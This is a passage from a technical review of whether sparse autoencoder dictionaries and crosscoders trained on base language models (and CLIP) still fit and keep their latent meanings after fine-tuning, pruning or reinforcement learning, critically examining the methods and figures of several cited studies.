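On Gemma v1 2B, the old dictionary was useless, with an error 16 times that of always guessing the average activation. The researchers attributed this to the weights, which differed far more between the base and chat versions than in other fine-tuned models. This explanation is plausible but rests on one failed pair of models. The failure doesn't extend to the whole Gemma family, since *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) notes that the first Gemma Scope technical report confirmed transfer to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

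The table leaves out a few extremely large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from the first token of a text and from line breaks. These are probably the massive activations described earlier. Including them raised the old dictionary's FVU on Qwen from 0.41 to 2.6, although they came from fewer than two tokens in a thousand. An FVU above 1 may therefore be a poor measure of how well the dictionary fits the other 99.8% of tokens. Further training on only 2.5 million chat-model activations lowered the old dictionary's FVU to 0.26, with the large activations included. For Mistral, 5 million tokens of further training gave a dictionary about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million.

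Both dictionaries did worse on conversations. On Mistral's own answers to about 50 instructions, the old dictionary raised the prediction loss from 0.16 to 0.49, and the new one, trained on the chat model, raised it to 0.46. Both still had recovered-loss scores over 97%, but each missed about half the variance. Since the new dictionary did almost as badly as the old one, most of the problem probably came from training both on the Pile rather than from fine-tuning.

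Another team tried more specialised fine-tuning, using a version of Mistral 7B trained for maths and a version of Gemma v1 2B trained to write Python, and found the same pattern. The old Mistral dictionary raised prediction loss by 0.15 on the base model and 0.16 on the maths model, while its FVU rose from 0.32 to 0.42. The old Gemma dictionary raised loss by 0.51 on the base model and 4.21 on the Python model, while its FVU rose from 0.03 to about 11. The Gemma failure was unsurprising because the Python model descended from the chat version of Gemma. Researchers could also have predicted it with a simple check, since the average cosine between a token's activations before and after fine-tuning was 0.96 for Mistral but only 0.67 for Gemma.

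The same team also took about 1,000 latents from each dictionary and correlated each latent's firing strengths on the two models. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. Roughly a tenth of the Gemma latents had a correlation above 0.8, so some latents may keep working even when the dictionary as a whole fails, although the team warned that this could be noise. The latents' direct effects on the next token had a similarity of 0.95 in Gemma, but the team realised that this showed only that the model's final output matrix had barely changed, because the decoder directions came from the same frozen dictionary both times.

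### When the activations move further

CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, gives a more extreme example. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on the original model's final image vectors, then fine-tuned CLIP to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The dictionary's FVU rose from 0.22 to 1.28, and only 19% of the original features remained in use.

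The evidence doesn't establish Morelli and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning erased about 80% of the model's concepts. A dictionary with an FVU above 1 can't show that a concept is gone, because the model may now represent it along a direction that the dictionary doesn't cover. But fine-tuning did more than rotate the representations, since a similarity measure that ignores rotations fell to 0.40, where identical representations score 1.

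CLIP didn't have to change this much to learn the task. When Morelli and colleagues added a penalty for moving the image vectors from their original values, the FVU stayed at 0.23. ImageNet accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 81.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 68.3% before fine-tuning.

Removing weights can do surprisingly little damage to the fit. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the main layers of Gemma 2 2B, which makes a model cheaper to run. In the residual stream, the original dictionary still explained 86.7% of the variance, compared with 88.3% for a dictionary trained on the compressed model. The gap was larger for the output of a single feed-forward block, at 63.1% against 75.0%. As with Qwen, the dictionary with the better reconstruction did not preserve the model's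 predictions better. In the residual stream, the new dictionary raised the prediction loss by 0.17 and the old one by 0.11, so a newly trained dictionary is an imperfect standard for judging an old one.

A follow-up explains why some changes to the weights do more harm than others. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, prove a bound on the error of a fixed dictionary. If an activation changes from $x$ to $x'$, with reconstructions $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{x}'$, their result amounts to

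$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|x' - \hat{x}'\|^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2} + (1 + L)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\|x' - x\|^2.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the typical size of the change in the activations, and $L$ is the most the reconstruction can change when the activation changes by one unit. The proof doesn't depend on the cause of the change, so it covers fine-tuning as well as compression.

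The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on which weights change. A change matters most when it acts on directions in which the layer's inputs are usually large. In the experiments, removing the smallest weights regardless of their inputs harmed the dictionaries more than the other compression methods did, and middle layers were the most sensitive. The total difference in weights is therefore only a rough guide to whether a dictionary will transfer, which is a reason for some caution about the explanation for Gemma v1 2B.

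The bound requires a finite $L$, but in JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries a tiny change in the activation can abruptly switch a latent on or off. The bound therefore doesn't strictly apply to the JumpReLU dictionaries that Gupte and colleagues used for their main experiments.

An old dictionary may fit poorly because it is out of date or because the new activations are harder for any dictionary to reconstruct. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* separates these effects by measuring the first as the old dictionary's error minus the error of a dictionary adapted to the new activations.

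How much worse a simple linear dictionary fits after fine-tuning depends on whether the main directions of the activations have turned. Suppose activations have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along a perpendicular axis, and the dictionary can keep only one direction. It keeps the first axis and has an FVU of 0.1. If fine-tuning doubles both variances, the FVU stays at 0.1. If fine-tuning turns the main axis by 30 degrees, the old direction captures $9\cos^2 30° + \sin^2 30° = 7$ of the 10 units of variance, so the FVU rises to 0.3. A dictionary adapted to the new activations would have an FVU of 0.1 again.

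The study then trained two real models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, for five rounds. In each round, the model learned only from text that its previous version had written. Control models trained on equal amounts of real text, to separate the effect of synthetic text from that of extra training. By the fifth round, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.1 times the control's for Pythia and 1.5 times for Gemma.

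Compared with the controls, the original Pythia dictionaries fitted worse with each round. In Gemma, the fit worsened a lot in a late layer, moderately in a middle layer and slightly in an early one. Training the old dictionaries further on the new activations closed most of the gap in reconstruction.

The latents themselves did not recover so consistently. The researchers trained simple probes on 35 classification tasks, such as recognising a person's profession or the language of a text, using either the best one, two or five latents or all of them. In Pythia, the probes with few latents stayed worse than in the control even after the dictionary had adapted, especially those with a single latent. Probes that used every latent did about as well as in the control, so the information was still there but had spread over more latents. This can happen when a dictionary's directions rotate without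 any loss of reconstruction. Gemma's probes showed no such consistent loss, and each model went through only one series of training runs, so the Pythia result may not be typical. The loss matters most to a company that relies on a single latent to trigger an alert.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Even a well-fitting dictionary misses part of each activation, called the residual. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear formula can predict about half of the residual from the original activation, so the residual is not just noise. Larger and smaller dictionaries also fit mostly the same passages poorly, which suggests that this kind of dictionary is poorly suited to some of what models represent.

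Fine-tuning leaves traces in the residual, the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, presented in 2026, tested whether activations can be used to detect that a document was in the fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into the dictionary's reconstruction and the residual, then trained a detector on each. The detector trained on the residual worked better in all ten pairings of a model and a dictionary, across six model architectures. Differences in document length, vocabulary or activation size did not explain the result.

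An auditor who looks only at latents could therefore miss evidence of what a model trained on, and suppressing latents could leave that evidence in place. The study tested for traces of particular documents, so it doesn't show that whole concepts such as "dangerous chemistry" move into the residual. But a concept introduced by fine-tuning could end up there, since the old dictionary has no latent for it. So a rise in FVU on one kind of text is worth investigating even if the overall FVU barely changes.

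### Why a good fit does not protect the labels

A low FVU shows that the dictionary can still rebuild most of the new activations by adding up its old directions. A latent's label describes which texts make it fire, which FVU doesn't measure. Suppose fine-tuning led a model to use its "poison" direction for recipes and its "recipe" direction for poisons. If the two topics were equally common and the directions equally strong, the activations as a whole would look much the same as before, and so would the FVU, even though both labels would be wrong.

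Real changes will rarely be so neat, but a single latent hardly affects the FVU in any case. If 100 latents contribute equally to each token's reconstruction, a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 accounts for about a millionth of the total.

CLIP provides evidence that latents can change while the fit stays good. In the version with the penalty, the FVU was 0.23, close to the original 0.22, but only 67% of the original features remained in use. Some of the other third may have been close to the TopK cut-off, where a tiny change can replace one latent with another. In language models, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* similarly found that activations before and after fine-tuning had a very high cosine similarity, while the latents that a base-model dictionary computed from them diverged significantly. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues likewise argue in *Feature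 Drift* that the old features stay relevant to a chat model, but that the way they activate drifts.

A change in which latents fire doesn't make their labels false either. Morelli and colleagues describe a photograph of a pirate ship that the original CLIP misclassified as a schooner. Its "schooner" latent fired most strongly, followed by its "pirate ship" latent. After fine-tuning with a penalty on activating new latents, the order was reversed and the classification was correct. Both labels still made sense, and only the strength of the activations had changed, which psychologists would call alpha change.

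Gupte, Zhang and Khalili accept that overall scores can hide such problems, since a score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of latents behaving incorrectly. They propose adding three tests from SAEBench. One checks whether latents for first letters still fire on the right words. The other two check whether removing the latents for a concept still affects a classifier for that concept and leaves other classifiers unchanged. They argue that if a dictionary passes these tests as well as the reconstruction tests, every standard analysis carries over to the changed model. The added tests are a clear improvement on reconstruction alone, but that conclusion is too strong because they cover only first letters and a small set of topics, such as professions and product reviews. A dictionary could pass them all even if its "dangerous chemistry" latent now fires on bleach.

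## Do the same latents respond to the same inputs after fine-tuning?

Latents often respond to different inputs after fine-tuning. When researchers run the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning and read both sets of activations with one dictionary, many of the latents that fire are different, even if the FVU has hardly changed. The labels could still be right, because the fine-tuned model may be using an old concept in new places. Researchers have to check the labels on the fine-tuned model to distinguish this from a change of meaning, and they have rarely done so.

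### An early attempt with separate dictionaries

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, followed features through fine-tuning in tiny one-layer language models. They trained a base model on English and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple stories. Each model had its own dictionary of 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as persisting if its firing strengths over three million tokens correlated above 0.8 with those of some latent in the other model's dictionary. Only 959 of the base model's latents, about 6%, persisted in either fine-tuned model.

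One latent that fired on variable assignments persisted in both fine-tuned models. Horn and Elliott scored, on a logarithmic scale, how closely it and its matches were tied to the "=" sign. The scores were 7.5 for the base model, 6.6 for the Lua model and 7.6 for the story model. Later studies mostly skipped small checks like this of whether a latent's label holds across models. A latent for Python's error handling had no good match after the Lua training. The closest candidate had a correlation of 0.41 with it and was seven times more active on other tokens.

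Horn and Elliott did not train a second dictionary on the unchanged base model, so their 6% cannot be compared with the difference that a new random seed alone would produce. Paulo and Belrose later found that this difference can be large. The dictionaries were also trained on different mixtures of text. Later studies avoid both problems by applying a single dictionary to both versions of a model.

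### Feature drift in six chat models

Galichin and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of six models, two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They chose layers at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. For each chosen layer of each base model, they trained a TopK dictionary with 65,536 latents, 100 of which fire per token, on 2 billion tokens of web text.

Galichin and colleagues changed the text and the model one at a time. Moving the base model from web text to real chat conversations raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2 to 3%. So most of the increase came from the change in text, and fine-tuning did little damage to the fit. The dictionaries trained on the base models did about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models. For Qwen, the FVU hardly changed,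 which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

Earlier researchers had explained this kind of transfer by the similarity of the activations before and after chat training. Galichin and colleagues thought that explanation incomplete. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through both versions of each model and kept only the tokens whose two activations had a cosine below 0.9. In the median model, these made up 13.0% of tokens in the early layer, 17.1% in the middle layer and 12.7% in the late one. On these tokens they computed an explained ratio (ER) and an intersection ratio (IR):

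$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}.$$

$x_{\text{base}}$ and $x_{\text{chat}}$ are the two models' activations for the same token, and $\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation. $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of latents that fire in each model. An explained ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The intersection ratio is the number of latents that fire in both models divided by the number that fire in at least one.

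The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and layers, and the intersection ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. Since 100 latents fire in each model, an intersection ratio of 0.1 means the two models share about 18 of them, and a ratio of 0.5 means they share about 67. Two sets of 100 chosen at random from the 65,536 latents would have about a one-in-seven chance of sharing any.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones. They call this feature drift, meaning that the old features stay relevant but fire in different contexts or with different strengths. They considered whether overlap was low because the dictionary represented the chat activations badly, and rejected this explanation because the FVU had risen by only 7 to 9%. But that figure is an average over all tokens of chat text, while the overlap comes from a selected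 minority of tokens in web text. The dictionary could fit that minority much worse without raising the average much.

The explained ratio applies to the right tokens, but the way those tokens were chosen makes it look better. For two activations of equal length with cosine $c$, the squared distance is $2(1-c)$ times the squared length, which is 0.2 times at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.02 times at 0.99. If the dictionary misses 0.1 of the squared length in both cases, the explained ratio is 0.5 at a cosine of 0.9 and 5 at 0.99. So a ratio of 0.5 shows that the dictionary captures part of what changed, but is weak evidence about whether it fits these tokens as well as it fits others.

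### How much overlap should we expect?

If two activations differ a lot and the dictionary reconstructs both reasonably well, their codes must also differ, so some loss of overlap on these tokens was almost guaranteed. A more informative test would check whether the overlap is lower than an arbitrary change of the same size would produce, but Galichin and colleagues report no control for that.

Near-ties are one reason to expect a low overlap. Suppose a TopK dictionary keeps the four highest-scoring latents per token. Before fine-tuning, latents A and B score 9 and 7, C and D score 2.02 and 2.00, and E and F are left out with 1.99 and 1.97. Fine-tuning then lowers C and D by 0.04 and raises E and F by 0.04, so A, B, E and F fire. Two of the six latents are active both times, which gives an overlap of 0.33, in the middle of the range that Galichin and colleagues found. The overlap is low because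 the intersection ratio counts weak and strong latents equally, but the two codes still have a cosine similarity of 0.94 because A and B haven't changed.

This often happens in real dictionaries, even when the model hasn't changed. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reworded texts without changing their meaning and checked which latents in GPT-2 kept firing. Rewording turned off 94.1% of the active latents closest to the TopK cut-off, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. The effect grew with the number of latents allowed to fire. Rare latents, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, kept firing after rewording 65% of the time when 32 latents could fire and 50% of the time when 128 could, even though reconstruction improved.

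Huang and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 9B, one of the six models in the drift study, using a dictionary with the same number of latents (65,536) and 64 active at a time. Rare latents again survived rewording about 65% of the time. These figures don't translate directly into an expected overlap after fine-tuning, because Huang and colleagues averaged each text's activations over its tokens, and rewording a text is different from changing a model's weights. But they show that a latent can stop firing even when the text's meaning stays the same.

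Other dictionary designs have a similar problem. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" in unchanged models, mostly with JumpReLU dictionaries. Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had fired on the noun. Where a lost latent had been active in an earlier layer, its score on the noun had usually fallen to around zero instead of becoming strongly negative. By the same count, Galichin and colleagues found that 33 to 82 of the base model's 100 latents were no longer active after fine-tuning. A loss of 33 is within the range that a few adjectives can produce. Noise alone probably doesn't explain a loss of 82, though we can't be sure without a control.

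A simple control would be to take a random vector of the same length as the change from fine-tuning, add it to each base activation, and measure the overlap again. Another is to change the weights without training the model. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) does this by storing the model's weights at lower precision, and it keeps the dictionary fixed. If chat training lowers the overlap much more than these changes do when they move activations equally far, near-ties are not the main explanation.

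### The refusal comparison

Galichin and colleagues also looked in detail at how the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuses harmful requests. Earlier researchers had linked refusal to a single direction, the average difference between the chat model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Galichin and colleagues ranked the base dictionary's latents by how much more they fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, separately in the base and chat models, and took the top 64 from each.

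Only five latents were in both lists. The best combination of the chat-derived latents had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base-derived latents. Interventions on the chat model also supported the view that the chat-derived latents play a causal role.

This is good evidence that directions learned from the base model can describe part of what the chat model does when it refuses. But a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length. The rest may involve more of the base model's latents, or directions that only the chat model uses, which a base dictionary lacks. Part of the gap between 0.51 and 0.34 is also built into the comparison, because the refusal direction and the better-scoring list both come from the chat model's activations.

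The count of five is hard to interpret because the prompt format also differed between the two models. The chat model received each request in its usual conversation format, and the base model received it as plain text followed by a line break. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), adding context or a wrapper around a prompt changed the active latents more than small local edits did. Running the chat model on the plain format would show how many of the 59 differences come from the format. Rankings like these are noisy even when the model stays the same, so it would also help to split the prompts in half and compare one model's top-64 lists for the two halves.

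### Reuse or a change of meaning?

Galichin and colleagues say both that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts and that it repurposes them. In the psychologists' terms, these are different claims. If a latent still detects the same concept and the chat model represents that concept in more places, the change is alpha change. If the latent has taken on a new purpose, the change is gamma change and the old label is wrong. The term "feature drift" covers both, as well as beta change.

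Suppose a base-model latent with the label "medical disclaimers" starts to fire on requests for weapons in the chat model.

| Type of change | What has happened | What a researcher would find |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | The chat model now thinks of disclaimers when it sees such requests | The old label predicts equally well in both models, once an independent measure shows where the concept is present |
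| Beta | The latent fires on traces that used to fall short | In the base model, the latent's score on these requests was just below the cut-off |
| Gamma | The latent now responds to danger in general | A label written from the chat model's texts differs from the old one, and the old label no longer predicts where the latent fires |

The overlap could be the same in every row, so researchers need the latents' scores before the TopK step and a new test of the labels on the chat model's activations to separate the three types. Galichin and colleagues report neither, and they did not label the refusal latents. They argue for reuse because the directions were already in the base dictionary. This shows that the chat model uses an old direction, but Suvorikova and colleagues proved that the same direction can have entirely different triggers.

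Another design from psychology would help here. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1979 proposal by Howard and colleagues to ask people, after a course, to rate again how they had been before it. That rating and the rating of their current state then presumably use the same standard, the one they hold after the course. The equivalent for a model is to apply the chat model's dictionary to the base model's activations. Galichin and colleagues already had such dictionaries but used them only as a benchmark for fit. If refusal-related latents in the chat dictionary were also nearly inactive in the base model, the rise would be less likely to depend on the choice of dictionary, though the labels would still need checking.

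### Supervised fine-tuning on a single task

Chat training changes many things at once. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* studies narrower training, with separate copies of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B each learning one task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school maths problems, refusing harmful requests or calling software tools. The first three tasks each used 2,000 examples, and the last used only 50. The table compares the activations before and after training, and then the latents that one frozen dictionary computed from them.

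| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence logic | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

All the figures are cosines. The cosines for the latents fell steadily during training, and deeper layers changed more. Near-ties in TopK selection can't explain this, because the dictionary used JumpReLU, so its latents didn't compete for a fixed number of places. A cosine also gives more weight to strong latents than the intersection ratio does. But JumpReLU latents still switch on or off abruptly at their thresholds, so small shifts may account for some of the fall.

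The study is only partly right to treat the gap between the two sets of figures as change that the activations conceal, because the two cosines have different baselines. Activations usually contain a large component that is nearly the same for every token, while the latents don't include the dictionary's fixed offset. Suppose this shared component is five times as long as the part that varies between tokens, and perpendicular to it. If fine-tuning replaced the varying part with something unrelated, the cosine between the activations would still be 25/26, or 0.96. An activation cosine of 0.96 can therefore accompany a large change in the parts that carry information about the token. Subtracting the average activation first would make the comparison fairer.

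The study also used existing labels to describe the latents most sensitive to the change. It pushed the original model's activations along the main directions in which training had moved them, and recorded which latents switched on or off. In layer 22, four of the ten affected latents (40%) for the sentence-logic task had labels about computer code, although the task contained no code. The study interprets this as collateral damage to unrelated features, but ten latents is a small sample, and there are other possible explanations. The labels may have been too narrow from the start, so that a "code" latent responds to any tightly structured text. Or the latents may have changed their meaning. The study used labels written for the original model and did not retest them after training.

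To count disrupted latents, the paper listed the ten most affected latents for each unusual direction of change. For refusal training, it found three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, so it reports 30 disrupted latents in layer 7 and only 10 in layer 22, a pattern that no other task showed. These totals don't show that refusal training affects more latents in early layers, because they depend only on the number of directions.

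### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on maths problems for 600 steps of reinforcement learning, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps. They then trained one TopK dictionary on the pooled activations of all the checkpoints, including the starting model, so that every checkpoint has the same set of directions without favouring the starting model.

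In a late layer, the overlap between the active latents and those of the starting model fell steadily from 1 to 0.716, while the FVU barely changed, going from 0.521 to 0.539. This dictionary has 32 active latents per token, so an overlap of 0.716 means that about 27 were shared. The change was much smaller than in the chat models, although Galichin and colleagues looked only at tokens whose activations had moved a lot. The dictionary also missed over half the variance throughout, and the overlap describes only the part it captured.

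Morelli and colleagues found an even clearer separation between fit and overlap in CLIP, the image model. Penalising added and removed features, instead of movement of the image vectors, made the FVU slightly worse (0.25 instead of 0.23) but raised the overlap with the original features from 0.67 to 0.78.

Du and colleagues found that about ten latents accounted for much of the change. Those that grew stronger fired on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that weakened fired on the people, objects and units in the problems, or on connecting words. Consistent with these changes, the share of answers inside the required tags rose from 9% to 53%, while the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose only from 28% to 31%.

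Du and colleagues measured the change at the last token of each prompt, but took these labels from the text that the model wrote afterwards. A latent that fires on paragraph breaks in an answer doesn't necessarily mean "paragraph break" at the end of a question. However, when they added the strengthened directions to the starting model's activations, 60% of its answers had the required tags, close to the level after training. So the formatting labels are probably about right for the group as a whole, although this result doesn't confirm any individual label.

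Different reinforcement-learning methods didn't always change the same latents. Across four methods, the changes in all latents had an average correlation of 0.42. For two of the methods, the lists of most weakened latents had an overlap of 0.61, but the lists of most strengthened latents had an overlap of only 0.28. A latent that is strengthened in one training run may therefore not be strengthened by reinforcement learning in general.

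### Predicting where fine-tuning will have an effect

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, also found that the change was concentrated in a few latents. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 817 maths problems with worked solutions. The 100 latents that changed most, out of 28,672, accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most affected latents to zero removed much of the model's mathematical ability, while zeroing random ones left most of it intact.

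They then tried to identify these latents before any fine-tuning by putting two of the worked solutions into the original model's prompt and recording which latents changed most. Of the top 100, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning later changed most. The same method worked much less well with the raw coordinates of the activations instead of latents.

To predict the effect on another subject, such as law or engineering, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the 100 predicted latents responded to worked examples from that subject. They expected a stronger response to mean a larger change in the model's test score. For three models, the correlation between prediction and outcome was between 0.77 and 0.81. A simpler version, based on how strongly the latents responded to the subject's questions, gave correlations from 0.60 to 0.90. They calculated these correlations on subjects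 they had picked for having the largest or smallest score changes, which tends to inflate a correlation.

The method predicts how much a score will change but not whether it will rise or fall. Most scores fell, and for Qwen the engineering score dropped by 9.8% and the law score by 0.2%. The predictions failed for reinforcement learning, where the worked solutions were a poor guide to which latents would change. When Zhang and colleagues used the latents that had actually changed, the correlation was strong again.

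Zhang and colleagues cite the first Gemma Scope report and assume, without testing it, that a latent usually represents similar concepts before and after fine-tuning. Their predictions don't depend on this assumption, because they use only the original model's activations. A latent's meaning could change completely during fine-tuning, and the latent could still correctly identify the subjects where the model's performance will change.

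## Which features are shared and which are new?

A base-model dictionary has no latents for anything that fine-tuning added, so researchers look for additions with a crosscoder trained on both models at once. Early crosscoders made too many latents look new. In one trained on Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 latents seemed to belong only to the chat model, but about two-thirds of them were also in the base model. Better training methods fix most of this error, but crosscoders still rely on the assumption that every latent fires equally in both models.

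### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, run the same text through both models and take the two activations for each token, $x^{\text{base}}$ and $x^{\text{chat}}$. An encoder combines them into a single code:

$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot x^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot x^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big).$$

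Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from that code:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

So latent $j$ fires with the same strength $z_j$ in both models but can add a different vector to each. Training minimises the two squared reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

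$$\lambda \sum_j z_j\,\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

The number of latents exclusive to one model depends heavily on the loss. The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors, but it could instead use the length of the two vectors concatenated. If the lengths are 1 and 0.1, dropping the short vector reduces the summed penalty from 1.1 to 1, but the joint penalty only from about 1.005 to 1. Summing therefore pushes short vectors to zero, which produces latents that belong to one model only. Delisle and Tan compared the two penalties on two training checkpoints of one model. With the summed penalty, 13.4% of latents were exclusive to the earlier checkpoint at the weakest setting and 0.1% at the strongest. With the joint penalty, there were none at any setting.

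Researchers sort the latents by their relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right).$$

A value of 0 means that the latent writes only to the base model, 0.5 that it writes equally to both models, and 1 that it writes only to the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies latents as base-only at values up to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9. A latent can therefore count as chat-only even if its base vector is a fifth as long as its chat vector.

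Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms of the latents' decoder vectors fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. The two decoder vectors of a shared latent nearly always pointed in almost the same direction, but for a few thousand latents the correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

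The design extends to more than two models. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) applies it to models trained on a series of tasks, and *SharedSAE* fits one code to four language models.

### Two ways to mistake an old feature for a new one

Minder and colleagues identified two ways that the summed penalty, usually called the L1 penalty, can make a latent look chat-only when the base model has it too.

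In complete shrinkage, the base model represents the concept more weakly, and the penalty removes its decoder vector altogether. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1.0 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.3 to the base model's, and let $\lambda = 0.6$. If the latent writes vectors of length $p$ and $q$ to the two models, the loss on a token is

$$(1.0 - p)^2 + (0.3 - q)^2 + 0.6\,(p + q),$$

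which is smallest at $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0$. The relative norm is then 1, although the true lengths would give 0.85. The base model's share of the concept ends up in its reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses two one-sided latents for a concept that both models have. Suppose both models represent refusal with the same unit vector. Out of 100 tokens, both models represent refusal on 60, only the base model does on 20, and only the chat model does on the other 20. Two different dictionaries can describe this perfectly.

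| Dictionary | Sparsity penalty, in units of $\lambda$ | Total latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent, one base-only and one chat-only | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 100 |
| One base-only and one chat-only latent | 80 + 80 = 160 | 160 |

Both dictionaries have the same L1 penalty, so L1 training does not favor the more informative one in the first row. In the other dictionary, the "chat-only" latent fires on 80 tokens, and the base model also represents refusal on 60 of them.

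Minder and colleagues detect both errors with latent scaling. They take a latent's chat decoder vector and find the multiple of it that best explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta\, z_j(i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - x_i^{\text{base}}\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i z_j(i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot x_i^{\text{base}}}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i z_j(i)^2}.$$

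They do the same for the chat model and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both.

They repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations to identify the cause. The error ratio uses what the crosscoder's other latents fail to reconstruct, so it is high after complete shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions, so it is high after latent decoupling. The two invented examples give these values.

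| Example | Overall ratio | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so neither example qualifies.

The BatchTopK loss should avoid most of these errors. It doesn't penalise the length of decoder vectors, so nothing shrinks them to zero. It also limits how many latents can fire, which favours the dictionary with 100 activations over the one with 160.

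### What happened to the 3,176 latents

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 fired per token. They then repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. In the table, a latent is "new" if its relative norm is at least 0.9. A new latent is also "false" if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

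| Fine-tuned model | New, L1 | False, L1 | New, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

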